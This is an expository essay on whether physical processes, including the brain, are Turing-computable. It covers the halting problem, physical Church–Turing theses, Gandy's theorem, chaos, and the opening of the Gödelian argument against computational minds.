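# Whether physical processes are computable, and what non-computable accounts of consciousness would have to claim

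## What computable means, and three claims that cannot all be true

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a fixed set of rules can solve. It developed in the 1930s, when logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could tell, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it was a theorem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such method exists. From the 1960s on, a few physicists and logicians asked a related question about nature, whether a computer with enough time and memory could work out what any physical system will do.

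Brains appear to be physical systems, so whether physical processes are computable bears on theories of mind. If every physical process is computable, a computer could in principle reproduce everything that a conscious brain does. Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, has argued since the late 1980s that it could not, and that physics must therefore contain undiscovered laws. Some people who share his doubts about computers think instead that the mind is not physical. Others accept that a computer could copy the brain's behaviour exactly but deny that the copy would feel anything. These groups do not always mean the same thing by "computable".

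### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. The memory is a tape of squares, and a head sits over one square at a time. The philosopher Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, lists six basic operations: shift the tape left, shift it right, read the symbol under the head, write a symbol there, change the machine's internal state, and halt. The program is a table that determines the next operation from the current state and symbol.

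To add 3 and 2, for example, the machine starts with the numbers written on its tape as strokes separated by a plus sign, 111+11. It moves along the tape to the plus sign, writes a stroke over it, and continues to the first blank square. Then it steps back one square, erases the stroke there and halts, leaving five strokes. Everything a modern computer does consists of long sequences of steps about as simple as these, and Turing showed that one "universal" machine can run the program of any other.

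A function pairs inputs with outputs, and it is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input, however long that takes. The philosopher Christopher Mole, in *The Unexplained Intellect*, gives the example of printing every way to colour a twenty-by-twenty grid in black and white. This is computable, but no real machine could finish it, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of nanoseconds since the universe began.

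Most functions are not computable, and a counting argument proves it. Every Turing machine has a finite description, so they all fit in a single numbered list, but the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are too numerous for any such list. Digital computers therefore "can compute only a tiny portion of all functions" (*Computation in Physical Systems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010).

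Turing found a specific problem that no program can solve. The halting problem is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose that some Turing machine H could always answer correctly, with either "halts" or "runs forever". We can number all the programs and use H to build a new program, D. Given a number *p*, D uses H to find out whether program *p* halts on input *p*. If H answers "halts", D loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops. D is also a program, so it has a number, *d*. If D halts on input *d*, then H answers "halts", so D loops forever. If D runs forever on input *d*, then H answers "runs forever", so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

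The proof rules out a single machine that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, and people can prove that many other programs never halt. The difficulty lies entirely with programs that run forever, because running one for any finite time cannot distinguish it from a program that is slow to halt.

### What the Church–Turing thesis is about

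Turing thought his machines captured everything that rules can do because of how people calculate. In 1936 a "computer" was someone who did sums for a living. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, set out the five assumptions that Turing made about such a worker. The worker's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the worker's state of mind. The worker can take in only a limited number of symbols at once, can shift their gaze only a limited distance between steps, and alters one symbol at a time. The worker also has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing then showed that a Turing machine can mimic every step such a person takes.

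Church had arrived at the same class of functions by a different route, and so had two other logicians, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post, within the same year. That agreement is part of the evidence for what Kleene later named the Church–Turing thesis. In its original form, the thesis is that any function a person could compute by rote, with pencil and paper and unlimited time and patience, is Turing-computable. Hardly anyone in the present debate disputes it. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, accepts it outright and treats the computability of the physical world as a further question.

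The Church–Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate, so whether physical processes are computable is a further question. The American philosopher John Searle overlooked this in 1992 when he argued that, since Church's thesis covers anything that can be described precisely as a set of steps, a digital computer must be able to simulate the brain. Copeland replies that the thesis covers only steps that a person could carry out by rote. A physical system might take other kinds of steps, and nothing that Church or Turing proved rules that out. Copeland calls the mistake the Church–Turing fallacy and finds it in the work of several other well-known philosophers of mind. Searle may well be right that a computer could simulate the brain, but the support for that has to come from physics and neuroscience.

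### Quantities that vary continuously

Turing machines work with discrete symbols, but most physical theories use continuous quantities, such as position and temperature, whose exact values may need infinitely many digits. The standard definition therefore counts a real number as computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any requested accuracy. For example, π is computable, although no machine can ever finish writing out its digits.

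Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* defines a real number *r* as computable if a machine can generate a sequence of fractions x₁, x₂, x₃, … that converges to *r*, and there is a computable function *d* such that |r − xₙ| < 1/2ᵐ whenever n ≥ d(m). In other words, every fraction from position d(m) onward is within 1/2ᵐ of *r*.

The guarantee is essential, because some well-defined numbers can be approximated but are not computable. One example is the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it does not. We can approximate it from below by running all the programs for longer and longer, changing a digit from 0 to 1 whenever another program halts. The approximations converge on the right value, but we can't calculate how far away they are at any stage, because a program near the top of the list may still halt.

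A function of continuous quantities is computable, roughly, if a program can approximate its output as closely as anyone requests, given accurate enough approximations to the inputs, and can also compute how accurate those must be. Addition is computable because, to get *x* + *y* to within a thousandth, one can find *x* and *y* each to within a two-thousandth and add the results. This works even if neither number is itself computable, provided that the approximations come from somewhere, such as a measurement. The function whose value is 1 when *x* is exactly zero and 0 otherwise is not computable, because however many zeros one has seen after the decimal point, a later digit might not be zero.

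This definition matters because a stricter one would settle the argument about physics immediately. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini pointed out that if space and time are continuous, almost every quantity in nature is a non-computable number, and no Turing machine can write down the exact input to a physical process. By that standard, even a rolling ball does something no computer can. Copeland and Shagrir accept this but answer that it makes the strict version of the thesis uninteresting. The version worth arguing about is whether a machine can simulate a physical system, meaning that it can compute, to any desired accuracy, a description of what the system does.

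### Determined but not computable

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing imagined adding to his machine a component he called an oracle. It returns the values of a non-computable function, such as the answers to the halting problem, and Turing deliberately left its inner workings unspecified. The machine writes a question on its tape, marks where the question begins and ends, and enters a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one of two other states, which stand for yes and no, and the program continues.

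Apart from the oracle, everything about such a machine is ordinary. It has a finite program and works through it one step at a time. Copeland draws a conclusion from this that upsets a common assumption in the philosophy of mind: a brain could be a machine that follows a program and still do things that no Turing machine could simulate. Copeland's word for information processing beyond the reach of Turing machines is hypercomputation. (Oracle machines have limits of their own, since none can solve the halting problem for machines of its own kind, a fact that causes trouble for some theories of choice.)

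An oracle also shows that "determined" and "computable" are different ideas. A process is determined if earlier facts and the laws fix what happens next, and this can be true even if no computer, however big, could calculate the outcome. Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) describes an imaginary universe like this. Klen, a reader of the book, summarises the example as follows in a physics forum question, *computability in classical physics*.

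The state of this universe at any moment is a pair of whole numbers, (*m*, *n*). Let U be a universal Turing machine. If U halts when given the input *m*, the next state is (*m* + 1, *n*). If U never halts on *m*, the next state is (*n* + 1, *m*). This is the only law, and it gives each state exactly one successor. Yet a Turing machine that could always work out the successor would solve the halting problem. For example, if it found that (5, 9) is followed by (6, 9), we would know that U halts on 5, and if it found (10, 5), we would know that U does not. Since no Turing machine can solve the halting problem for a universal machine, none can always predict this universe's next state.

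The forum reader asked why the next state should be (*m* + 1, *n*) if U stops. Penrose simply stipulated this rule, which resembles nothing physicists have found. It serves only to prove that a world can be fully determined but not computable.

An undetermined process can also produce a computable record. Suppose each toss of a coin is pure chance, and the coin happens to land heads every time, forever. Nothing beforehand fixed any of those results, but a very short program prints the entire record. So being undetermined is neither necessary nor sufficient for human choices to be non-computable.

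### Three forms of the physical thesis

Physicists and philosophers often use the name "physical Church–Turing thesis" for several theses that nature never goes beyond Turing machines. Piccinini separated a modest form from a bold one. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak added a stronger, "super-bold" form in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (2018).

Under the modest thesis, every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable. A counterexample would be a device that could take any program and reliably show whether it ever halts. Several theorists have designed such devices on paper, some of which exploit the way that black holes slow time. How much the modest thesis covers depends on what counts as computing. Under the criteria in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people must, among other things, be able to choose the input, read the output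 without error, repeat the process, and state the rule linking input to output without mentioning the process itself. A non-computable change in matter that nobody could set up or read would therefore not refute the modest thesis.

The bold form is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy, whether or not anyone would call that system a computer. The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch proposed it separately in 1985. Penrose's imaginary universe, if it were real, would refute it. So would a particle that passes between two magnets and swerves left or right depending on whether some Turing machine halts, a local example that Penrose sketched in a later book and that a commenter on Mole's essay recalls. Mole accepts the point, replying in *The Unexplained Intellect* that the physical thesis assumes there are no "oracles" in the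 laws of nature.

The super-bold thesis covers every question about how a physical system behaves, including questions about its whole future. A simulation can answer where Mars will be in a thousand years, but it may run for ever without settling whether the solar system will always stay stable. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would refute the thesis. Each of its steps is easy to simulate, but no Turing machine can determine in every case whether it will ever halt. In 1990 the physicist Christopher Moore described a similar system, in which a particle bounces between mirrors inside a square and its path imitates a universal Turing machine. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the particle ever enters the region of the square that corresponds to halting. Copeland and Shagrir doubt that anyone could build this system, because the mirrors would have to place the particle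 with practically infinite precision.

The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, and the bold one implies the modest one. A working halting machine would therefore refute all three, but an undecidable question about the far future of a crystal or a planet would count against only the super-bold one. Copeland and Shagrir regard all three as empirical hypotheses and think nobody yet knows whether any of them is true.

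For arguments about the mind, the bold form is the one that matters. There might well be questions about a brain's unlimited future that no algorithm can answer, but if unlimited memory is possible, the same would be true of an ordinary computer left running. A brain would differ from every digital computer if no Turing machine could simulate what it does from one moment to the next.

### The inconsistent triad

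With "computable" understood in this way, as open to simulation by a Turing machine to any accuracy, consider three claims:

1. The mind does something non-computable.
2. Everything physical is computable.
3. The mind is physical.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If the mind is physical and everything physical is computable, then the mind cannot do anything non-computable. We therefore have to reject at least one of the claims, and most positions in the debate can be classified by which one they reject.

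Mole gives up the claim that the mind does something non-computable. He thinks we should believe the physical thesis in something like its bold form, and he uses it as a constraint on psychology. He argues in *The Unexplained Intellect* that if we found that no Turing machine could model intelligence as we conceive of it, we should change our conception, because no physical system could have intelligence of that kind and its existence would be inexplicable. This argument depends on the physical thesis. Mole concedes in his replies to comments that the thesis is unproved and that its truth depends on what the laws of nature happen to be. Someone who thinks the laws contain non-computable elements would find a non-computable mind no more miraculous than any other consequence of those laws.

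Penrose gives up the claim that everything physical is computable. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that human mathematical understanding cannot be algorithmic. The equations of classical and quantum physics seem to him essentially computable, so he concludes that the non-computability "must lie in hitherto undiscovered laws". He also firmly believes that the mind is physical. He thinks brains produce consciousness through the same laws that hold everywhere else in the universe, though only in very special conditions of organisation. He also holds that consciousness affects what an animal does, since otherwise natural selection could not have favoured it.

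Penrose's view is only one way to reject the physical thesis. Copeland offers the hypothesis that the brain is an oracle machine, or that only an oracle machine could simulate it, without claiming that either is true. He argues that someone could drop the assumption that everything physical is computable and keep nearly all of the usual picture of the mind as a machine. The machine would still have a finite program and definite operations, but at least one of those operations would be beyond any Turing machine.

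Of the three claims, the philosopher John Lucas and Gödel himself reject the one that the mind is physical. Lucas published the best-known version of the Gödel argument in 1961 and inferred that science could never exhaust the human mind. Gödel, more cautiously, thought his theorems needed a further premise, that no mathematical question is in principle beyond us, before anything followed about the mind. But he found the conclusion likely, and Copeland and colleagues report his view that the brain is "a computing machine connected with a spirit". On this view, the physics of the brain can be fully computable, because the part of the mind that escapes computation is not physical.

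### Behaviour and experience

All three claims are only about what the mind *does*. Many people who say that consciousness is not computable don't dispute that a computer could predict every movement and word of a conscious person. They mean that the computer would not be conscious.

The behavioural claim is that a conscious brain does something no Turing machine could simulate. The constitutive claim is that a simulation could match everything a conscious brain does and still lack experience. Penrose makes the behavioural claim. Searle makes the constitutive one, and thinks a computer could simulate the brain in the same sense that it could simulate the weather or the New York stock exchange, but that the brain is not a computer. Copeland lists comparisons that writers with this view like to use, including hurricanes, the orbits of planets and the digestion of a pizza. A program can compute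 a description of a hurricane to any desired precision without making anything wet. Simulating a storm means computing what it does, whereas instantiating one means having its properties, including wetness.

Penrose makes a similar distinction when he discusses physicists who think that the universe is a computer. Even if a computation could reproduce every detail of how the universe changes, he says, the universe "would be something more than this" if it did anything further, such as giving reality to what the computation describes. The constitutive claim applies the same thought to minds.

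The position opposed to the constitutive claim is computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on. The fact that a simulated hurricane gets nothing wet does not refute this view, because some things do survive simulation. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. The hurricane comparison does not show whether consciousness is like addition, as functionalists think, or like wetness, as their opponents think.

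If the constitutive claim replaces the first claim in the triad, the three claims are consistent: a simulation could match everything the mind does and still lack experience, everything physical is computable, and the mind is physical. Someone who holds all three doesn't need new laws of nature, a spirit or an oracle in the brain, just as a meteorologist doesn't need non-computable physics to explain why simulated rain is dry. The behavioural claim requires more. Anyone who makes it has to say where in the brain the simulation would go wrong, and then either find non-computable physics there or explain how something non-physical acts there.

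## The case that every physical process, including the brain, is computable

The usual reason for thinking that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does comes from physics. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the known laws of physics, a Turing machine can compute what any finite physical system will do, to any requested accuracy, given an accurate enough description of how it starts.
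2. A brain is a finite physical system, and the known laws govern it.
3. So a Turing machine can simulate a brain to any requested accuracy.

Anyone who denies the conclusion has to deny a premise. Penrose and those who think the mind is not physical deny the second premise, because they think something besides the known laws affects what the brain does. The argument does not depend on how long the simulation would take, and it leaves open whether a simulated brain would have experiences.

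The premise about physical laws is the more ambitious one because it covers every finite system, not just those already simulated. In 2018, Copeland and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence against it, but that is weak support without some reason to expect that no counterexample exists. The main reasons given are that there are limits on how much information a finite region can hold and how fast information can travel.

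### Finite information

Wolfram expected his 1985 version of the bold thesis to hold if a finite volume contains a finite amount of information and information moves at a finite rate. Relativity limits how fast information can move. In 1981, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the best-known limit on the amount of information from the thermodynamics of black holes. Under his limit, the information in a region cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times its energy. For a brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

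That number is enormous but finite. If a system has finitely many possible states and an unchanging law, a finite table can list each state next to its successor, and a program that contains the table can always look up what happens next. Penrose's imaginary universe is non-computable only because it has infinitely many states, one for every pair of whole numbers. Nobody could write out the table for a brain, but a function is computable if a correct program exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

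Deutsch's principle, also from 1985, is stricter than Wolfram's because it requires a universal machine to simulate every finite physical system perfectly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), which rejects the argument from physics, notes Deutsch's finding that ordinary Turing machines could not do this for quantum systems. He therefore described a universal quantum computer that could. Using quantum computers does not change which functions are computable, because a person with pen and paper could simulate one by multiplying matrices, as *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) explains. The simulation would be hopelessly slow, since describing 300 interacting two-state particles can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

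### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy, a logician and Turing's only PhD student, had already proved a result of this kind for a large class of machines in 1980. He noticed that Turing's analysis of calculation applied to a human clerk, who alters one symbol at a time, whereas a machine can alter any number at once. Gandy considered deterministic mechanical devices that work in discrete steps. He assumed that a machine's parts have some minimum size and that no effect travels faster than light. He then stated four principles that he thought any such device must satisfy, and proved that a device satisfying them can compute only what a Turing machine can.

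Copeland and colleagues explain the principles using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. Gandy's principles, roughly stated, are these:

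- A set of possible states and a rule that turns each state into the next are enough to describe the machine. In Life, a state is a pattern of on and off cells, and the rule is the one above.
- The structure of a state has limited complexity. A machine's parts can have parts of their own, but only down to a fixed number of levels. A Life pattern is just a list of pairs of adjacent cells, however large the grid.
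- Every state consists of a limited number of kinds of basic part. In Life, a few kinds of pair, such as on–off and on–on, are enough to build any pattern.
- Only a limited neighbourhood affects what each part does next. In Life, this is the eight surrounding cells.

Gandy thought the principle about neighbourhoods, which he called local causation, was the most important. It follows from his two physical assumptions, because a signal can travel only a limited distance in a limited time, and only a limited number of parts of a minimum size fit within that distance.

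Arrighi and Dowek give a short proof of a version of the theorem. They divide space into equal cubes, each with finitely many possible states. A cube's next state depends only on the cubes near it, so a finite table gives the next state for every possible arrangement. For Life, the table has 512 rows, because a cell and its eight neighbours can be on or off in 2⁹ ways. The same table applies everywhere and at all times, and at the start all but finitely many cubes are in a resting state. A program can therefore go through the active cubes one by one, look up each one's next state, and repeat.

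They also show how computability could fail without each assumption. If the laws could vary from place to place, the hundredth cube in a long row might flip its contents only if the hundredth program halts, and likewise for the other cubes. Checking which cubes flipped would then solve the halting problem. If one cube could have infinitely many states, its law could be a non-computable function. If the starting arrangement could be anything, it might already contain the answers. On this account, a physical world is computable if it has uniform laws, limits on the speed and density of information, and a starting state with no non-computable information.

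According to *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of the search for hypercomputers, Gandy's principles are reasonable because they respect relativity and quantum mechanics. Arrighi and Dowek argue that one of his assumptions, that a finite region has finitely many possible states, conflicts with quantum mechanics, because even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, has infinitely many. But measuring a qubit can give only two results, and nobody can retrieve more than one bit from it. They therefore replaced Gandy's assumption with the weaker one that any measurement of a finite region has finitely many possible results, and proved a quantum version of Gandy's theorem.

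Their proof treats space and time as discrete, and it excludes quantum states whose description involves non-computable numbers. Some such restriction is necessary because, as the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out, the general rules of quantum theory permit an operation that takes any number *i* and records whether the *i*th program halts. Nobody has suggested how to carry out this operation. The case for computability therefore depends on which quantum processes actually occur, as well as on the form of the theory.

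### The assumption hidden in Gandy's proof

Copeland and Shagrir point out that Gandy, in describing a machine as a sequence of states, also assumed that each state depends on the one immediately before it. They call this property Gandy determinism and argue that a machine could be fully deterministic without it.

Suppose the first step of a game of Life takes half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour, and so on, so that infinitely many steps fit into one hour. Some large Life patterns imitate Turing machines. Suppose the game starts with one of those, and a lamp comes on at the end of the hour if the imitated machine has never halted. We could then learn whether the machine halts by looking at the lamp. The starting pattern and the rules completely determine whether the lamp comes on, but Gandy's proof does not apply, because the game has no last step and so no state comes immediately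 before the one at the end of the hour.

No real game could speed up without limit, although the black-hole devices mentioned earlier might get the same result by slowing an observer's time. Copeland and colleagues conclude that Gandy's theorem does not settle whether every deterministic machine is computable. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, sees little reason to think that neurons, which are small and occupy an ordinary region of space, could use anything so exotic.

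A more serious limitation for brains is that Gandy explicitly excluded analogue machines, whose quantities vary continuously. Neuroscientists normally describe the voltages and chemical concentrations in neurons as continuous, so Gandy's theorem applies to a brain only if a description with finitely many states could capture everything that affects what the brain does. Bekenstein's limit is a reason to think such a description exists, but it is a general result about information, not a finding about neurons.

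### A computable universe need not be a computer

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who built the first working general-purpose programmable computer in 1941, went further than any of these and proposed in a 1969 book that the universe is a computer. He thought it might be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, and that particles might be patterns moving across the grid.

Copeland and colleagues think Zuse's thesis is false, partly because of what they call the implementation problem. A computation needs hardware, and the hardware cannot be a product of the computation it carries out. Conway first played the Game of Life with plastic counters on a Go board, and no pattern in the game could have produced the counters. So if everything physicists know about is a pattern in some underlying computation, the hardware must be something they don't know about.

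They consider several replies. A defender of Zuse could suppose that some unknown substance does the computing, but there is no independent reason to believe in it. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that abstract mathematical objects could serve as the hardware, but these never change, and computing is a process of change. A defender could also treat the theory as a useful device for making predictions, but that gives up the claim that the universe really is a computer. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that observers create the underlying information by asking yes-or-no questions of nature, but observers are part of the universe they would have to be creating. Finally, one could say that we can never know what the hardware is, but that leaves the problem unsolved.

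None of this affects the argument about brains. Astronomers can compute the orbits of the planets without supposing that the planets do calculations, and the premise about physical laws requires only that someone could in principle compute every other physical process too.

### The Church–Turing fallacy

The difference between being computable and being a computer also applies to the mind. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) uses the example of the Watt governor, a mechanical device that keeps a steam engine running steadily. Engineers can write equations for the governor and simulate it, but most people would say that it responds to physical forces without computing anything.

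Computationalism is the view that computations in the brain explain our mental abilities. Trying to derive it from the Church–Turing thesis, as many writers have, is another case of the Church–Turing fallacy. Piccinini cites, for example, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a computer with the right program and enough memory and time could compute any "rule-governed input–output function". But no computer can follow the rule "answer yes if the program halts and no if it doesn't" in every case, even though the rule is clear. To apply the thesis to the brain, one would first have to show that a clerk could calculate the brain's functions.

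Piccinini argues that the physical versions of the thesis do not help either. The modest version implies that if the brain computes, it computes only what a Turing machine can. It leaves open whether the brain computes at all, and some physical systems, such as stomachs, do not. The bold version implies that a Turing machine could generate the brain's responses, but it implies the same about the weather, so it does not identify anything that distinguishes minds from the weather.

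The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a theory of intelligence must eventually break it down into steps that need no intelligence, or else it would explain one intelligent agent by putting another inside it. He inferred that the steps must be computable in Church's sense. Piccinini accepts that the explanation has to end in unintelligent parts, but points out that these could be mechanisms rather than steps in a procedure. We can explain digestion by describing what the parts of the stomach do, without supposing that the stomach follows instructions.

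If the argument from physics succeeds, it shows that a computer could calculate what a thinking brain will do. That is enough to refute the behavioural claim, but it does not show that thinking is computation.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers and got completely different weather. Because digital computers round numbers, some scientists doubt that they can simulate chaotic systems at all, including brains. In a 2019 interview with Tufts Now, the chemist Peter Coveney said that chaotic behaviour is "richer than any digital computer can capture". In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026) used Coveney's work to argue that we should not assume a digital machine could reproduce a mind.

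*A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) reports systematic errors in the statistics that computers produce for a family of simple chaotic systems. One of the simplest is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step deletes the first digit after the point. Starting from 0.1011, the map gives 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1, then 0. The map is chaotic because deleting digits makes later ones more important, so two numbers that first differ in their hundredth digit differ in their first digit after 99 steps.

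Suppose a computer stores 53 binary digits after the point, roughly what the common "double precision" format provides. Each step deletes one digit, so whatever the starting number, the result reaches exactly zero within 53 steps and stays there. The true map may never reach zero. Starting from one third, which is 0.010101… in binary, it alternates between one third and two thirds forever.

Coveney told the Science Museum that such errors "do not disappear as numerical precision is increased". This is correct for any fixed number of digits. With a thousand digits, the computer reaches zero within a thousand steps. But a Turing machine has unlimited memory and can use more digits for longer runs. Each step removes one digit, so computing the value after *t* steps to within 1/2ᵏ requires the first *t* + *k* digits of the starting number. Computing the value after a million steps to within about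 a thousandth requires 1,000,010 digits, or about 125 kilobytes.

*Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) showed something similar for a broad class of one-dimensional maps. A program can follow them to any accuracy if it increases its precision with the length of the run. The number of digits it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how quickly nearby starting points separate. For a standard example, the logistic map x → 3.75x(1 − x), Spandl's simplest estimate is about 1.9 binary digits per step, so computing 100,000 steps correctly to six decimal places takes about 24 kilobytes of precision. Chaos increases the computation needed to simulate these systems, but they are still computable in the sense defined earlier.

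The errors are a problem for scientists who use fixed precision, though the doubling map is an extreme case. According to *When Chaos Meets Computers*, specialists already knew about its collapse, and the result does not carry over directly to most chaotic systems. Simulations of other systems fail less severely. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), every computed sequence for the Gauss map, another chaotic system, eventually repeats because the computer has only finitely many numbers. But each computed sequence also stays close to a true sequence with a slightly different starting point. The simulation therefore shows something the system could have done, though not what it would do from the exact start requested.

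Piccinini lists chaos among the limits on computer models, because a model's predictions of a chaotic system soon diverge from what people observe. This happens mainly because nobody can measure the system's starting state exactly. A second brain built to match the first as closely as anyone could measure would diverge from it for the same reason, so the divergence does not show that a brain does anything a computer can't.

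### Whether anyone could find the model

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible. As materialists, they do not think anything non-physical moves the brain. They say that mathematics can only partially model complex systems such as brains, which exchange energy with their surroundings, keep changing in kind, and depend heavily on context.

In reply to the argument from physics, they say that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, a simulation would need the equations for a particular brain and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that constantly affects them. Nobody has this information, and they think nobody could get it. They add that they are not claiming a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

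This makes their conclusion much weaker than "mathematically impossible" suggests. In the same paper, they write that processes nobody can model mathematically are not computable, but computability theory doesn't use the word that way. For example, a function could give 1 for every input if it rained in Paris on some particular day a million years ago, and 0 otherwise. We will probably never know whether it rained, but the function is computable because one of two very short programs gives the right answers. Similarly, a brain could be computable even if nobody ever finds the program.

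Their more technical argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a coin each round, and heads multiplies their wealth by 1.5 while tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who gets equal numbers of heads and tails ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds, almost everyone loses nearly everything, while the average rises because of a few lucky people.

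Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a less regular way than the gamble. The future may therefore not resemble the past data a machine learns from, and even an exact simulation of one brain would show only one of the ways things could go.

This is a good reason to doubt that machine learning will always generalise, but it does not bear on whether the brain is computable. A few lines of code can simulate the gamble, even though it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human brains respond sensibly to new situations without preparation. If a Turing machine could simulate the physical processes by which brains do this, then some program can do it too, and the question is whether anybody could find it. The program might not have to copy a particular person down to the last particle. Landgrebe and Smith think it would have to model the whole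 system, since intoxication and brain disease show how much harm a partial disruption can do. These cases show that some details matter, but many others do not, since a brain works normally while its molecules are constantly being replaced.

### Whether anything in cognition escapes

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands give a reason to think cognition is computable that does not rely on fundamental physics. To survive, an organism has to respond consistently to its surroundings. If the same internal state and the same stimulus always lead to the same next state, the organism's behaviour follows something like the table of a Turing machine, even if nothing in its body resembles a program. They add that physicists' proofs that a question about a physical system is undecidable always rely on some kind of infinity, so the proofs apply to models and have not yet been shown to apply to nature.

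However, a system can behave consistently without being computable, as Penrose's imaginary universe does. The inference from consistent to computable behaviour works if an organism has only finitely many relevant states, so it depends on the same limit on information as the argument from physics.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also describe a case that might seem to count against computability. Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design circuits that steered a robot by sight, testing the designs on a physical chip. The resulting circuits relied on subtle electrical effects in that particular chip, and they worked much less well on another chip, or even on another part of the same one. The simplified circuits and algorithms that the researchers derived from them did not reproduce the behaviour. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say it is hard to see how anyone could separate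 these dynamics from the material. But they concede that a full account of the physics might explain them, and a simulation based on that account might succeed where the simplified models failed. The experiment shows that a model can leave out something important, and models of neurons could well do the same.

The possible exception they find most interesting is agency, the ability to decide what to do. They argue that if every cognitive process is a chain of computable steps, an agent could not make a decision at any point in the chain, so our experience of deciding must be false. They suggest that living things may have evolved to exploit some non-computable physical process, perhaps one with a very small influence, since too much disruption would destroy the order that keeps them alive.

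But the difficulty comes from determinism rather than computability. In Penrose's universe, too, each state fixes the next, so an agent there would have no more room to intervene than in a computable world. If fixed outcomes rule out real decisions, agency needs an outcome that earlier states do not fix, and a non-computable law would not provide one. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer their proposal as a conjecture and do not identify any brain process that would play this part.

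## The argument from Gödel's theorem that human thought is not computable

If people can do anything that no Turing machine could simulate, the argument from physics has a false premise. The best-known candidate for such an ability is mathematics. Several writers, Penrose at the greatest length, have used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that human mathematicians can establish truths that no program can.

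### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has a few axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In this argument, formal systems and Turing machines are interchangeable. A machine can list a system's theorems by working through every possible proof in order of length, and logicians can recast any machine that prints statements as a formal system.

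Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that contains some basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), the proof would be a finite object that could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G(F) has a proof, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. The first incompleteness theorem is that every such system, if consistent, fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. The second is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

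Both theorems concern statements that a particular program never halts. For example, F's consistency means that a program searching F's proofs for one of "0 = 1" will run forever. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman recalls David Hilbert's observation that F is consistent exactly when every non-halting statement it proves is true. If F proved that a program never halts and the program did halt, F could also prove that it halts by checking the finite run, so F would be inconsistent.

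People can often prove statements that a given formal system cannot. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system that adds axioms about sets of numbers can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The stronger system cannot prove its own consistency, but a still stronger one can prove it, and so on.

### Gödel's disjunction and Lucas's argument

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. This conclusion is more cautious than the claim that people can outdo every formal system.

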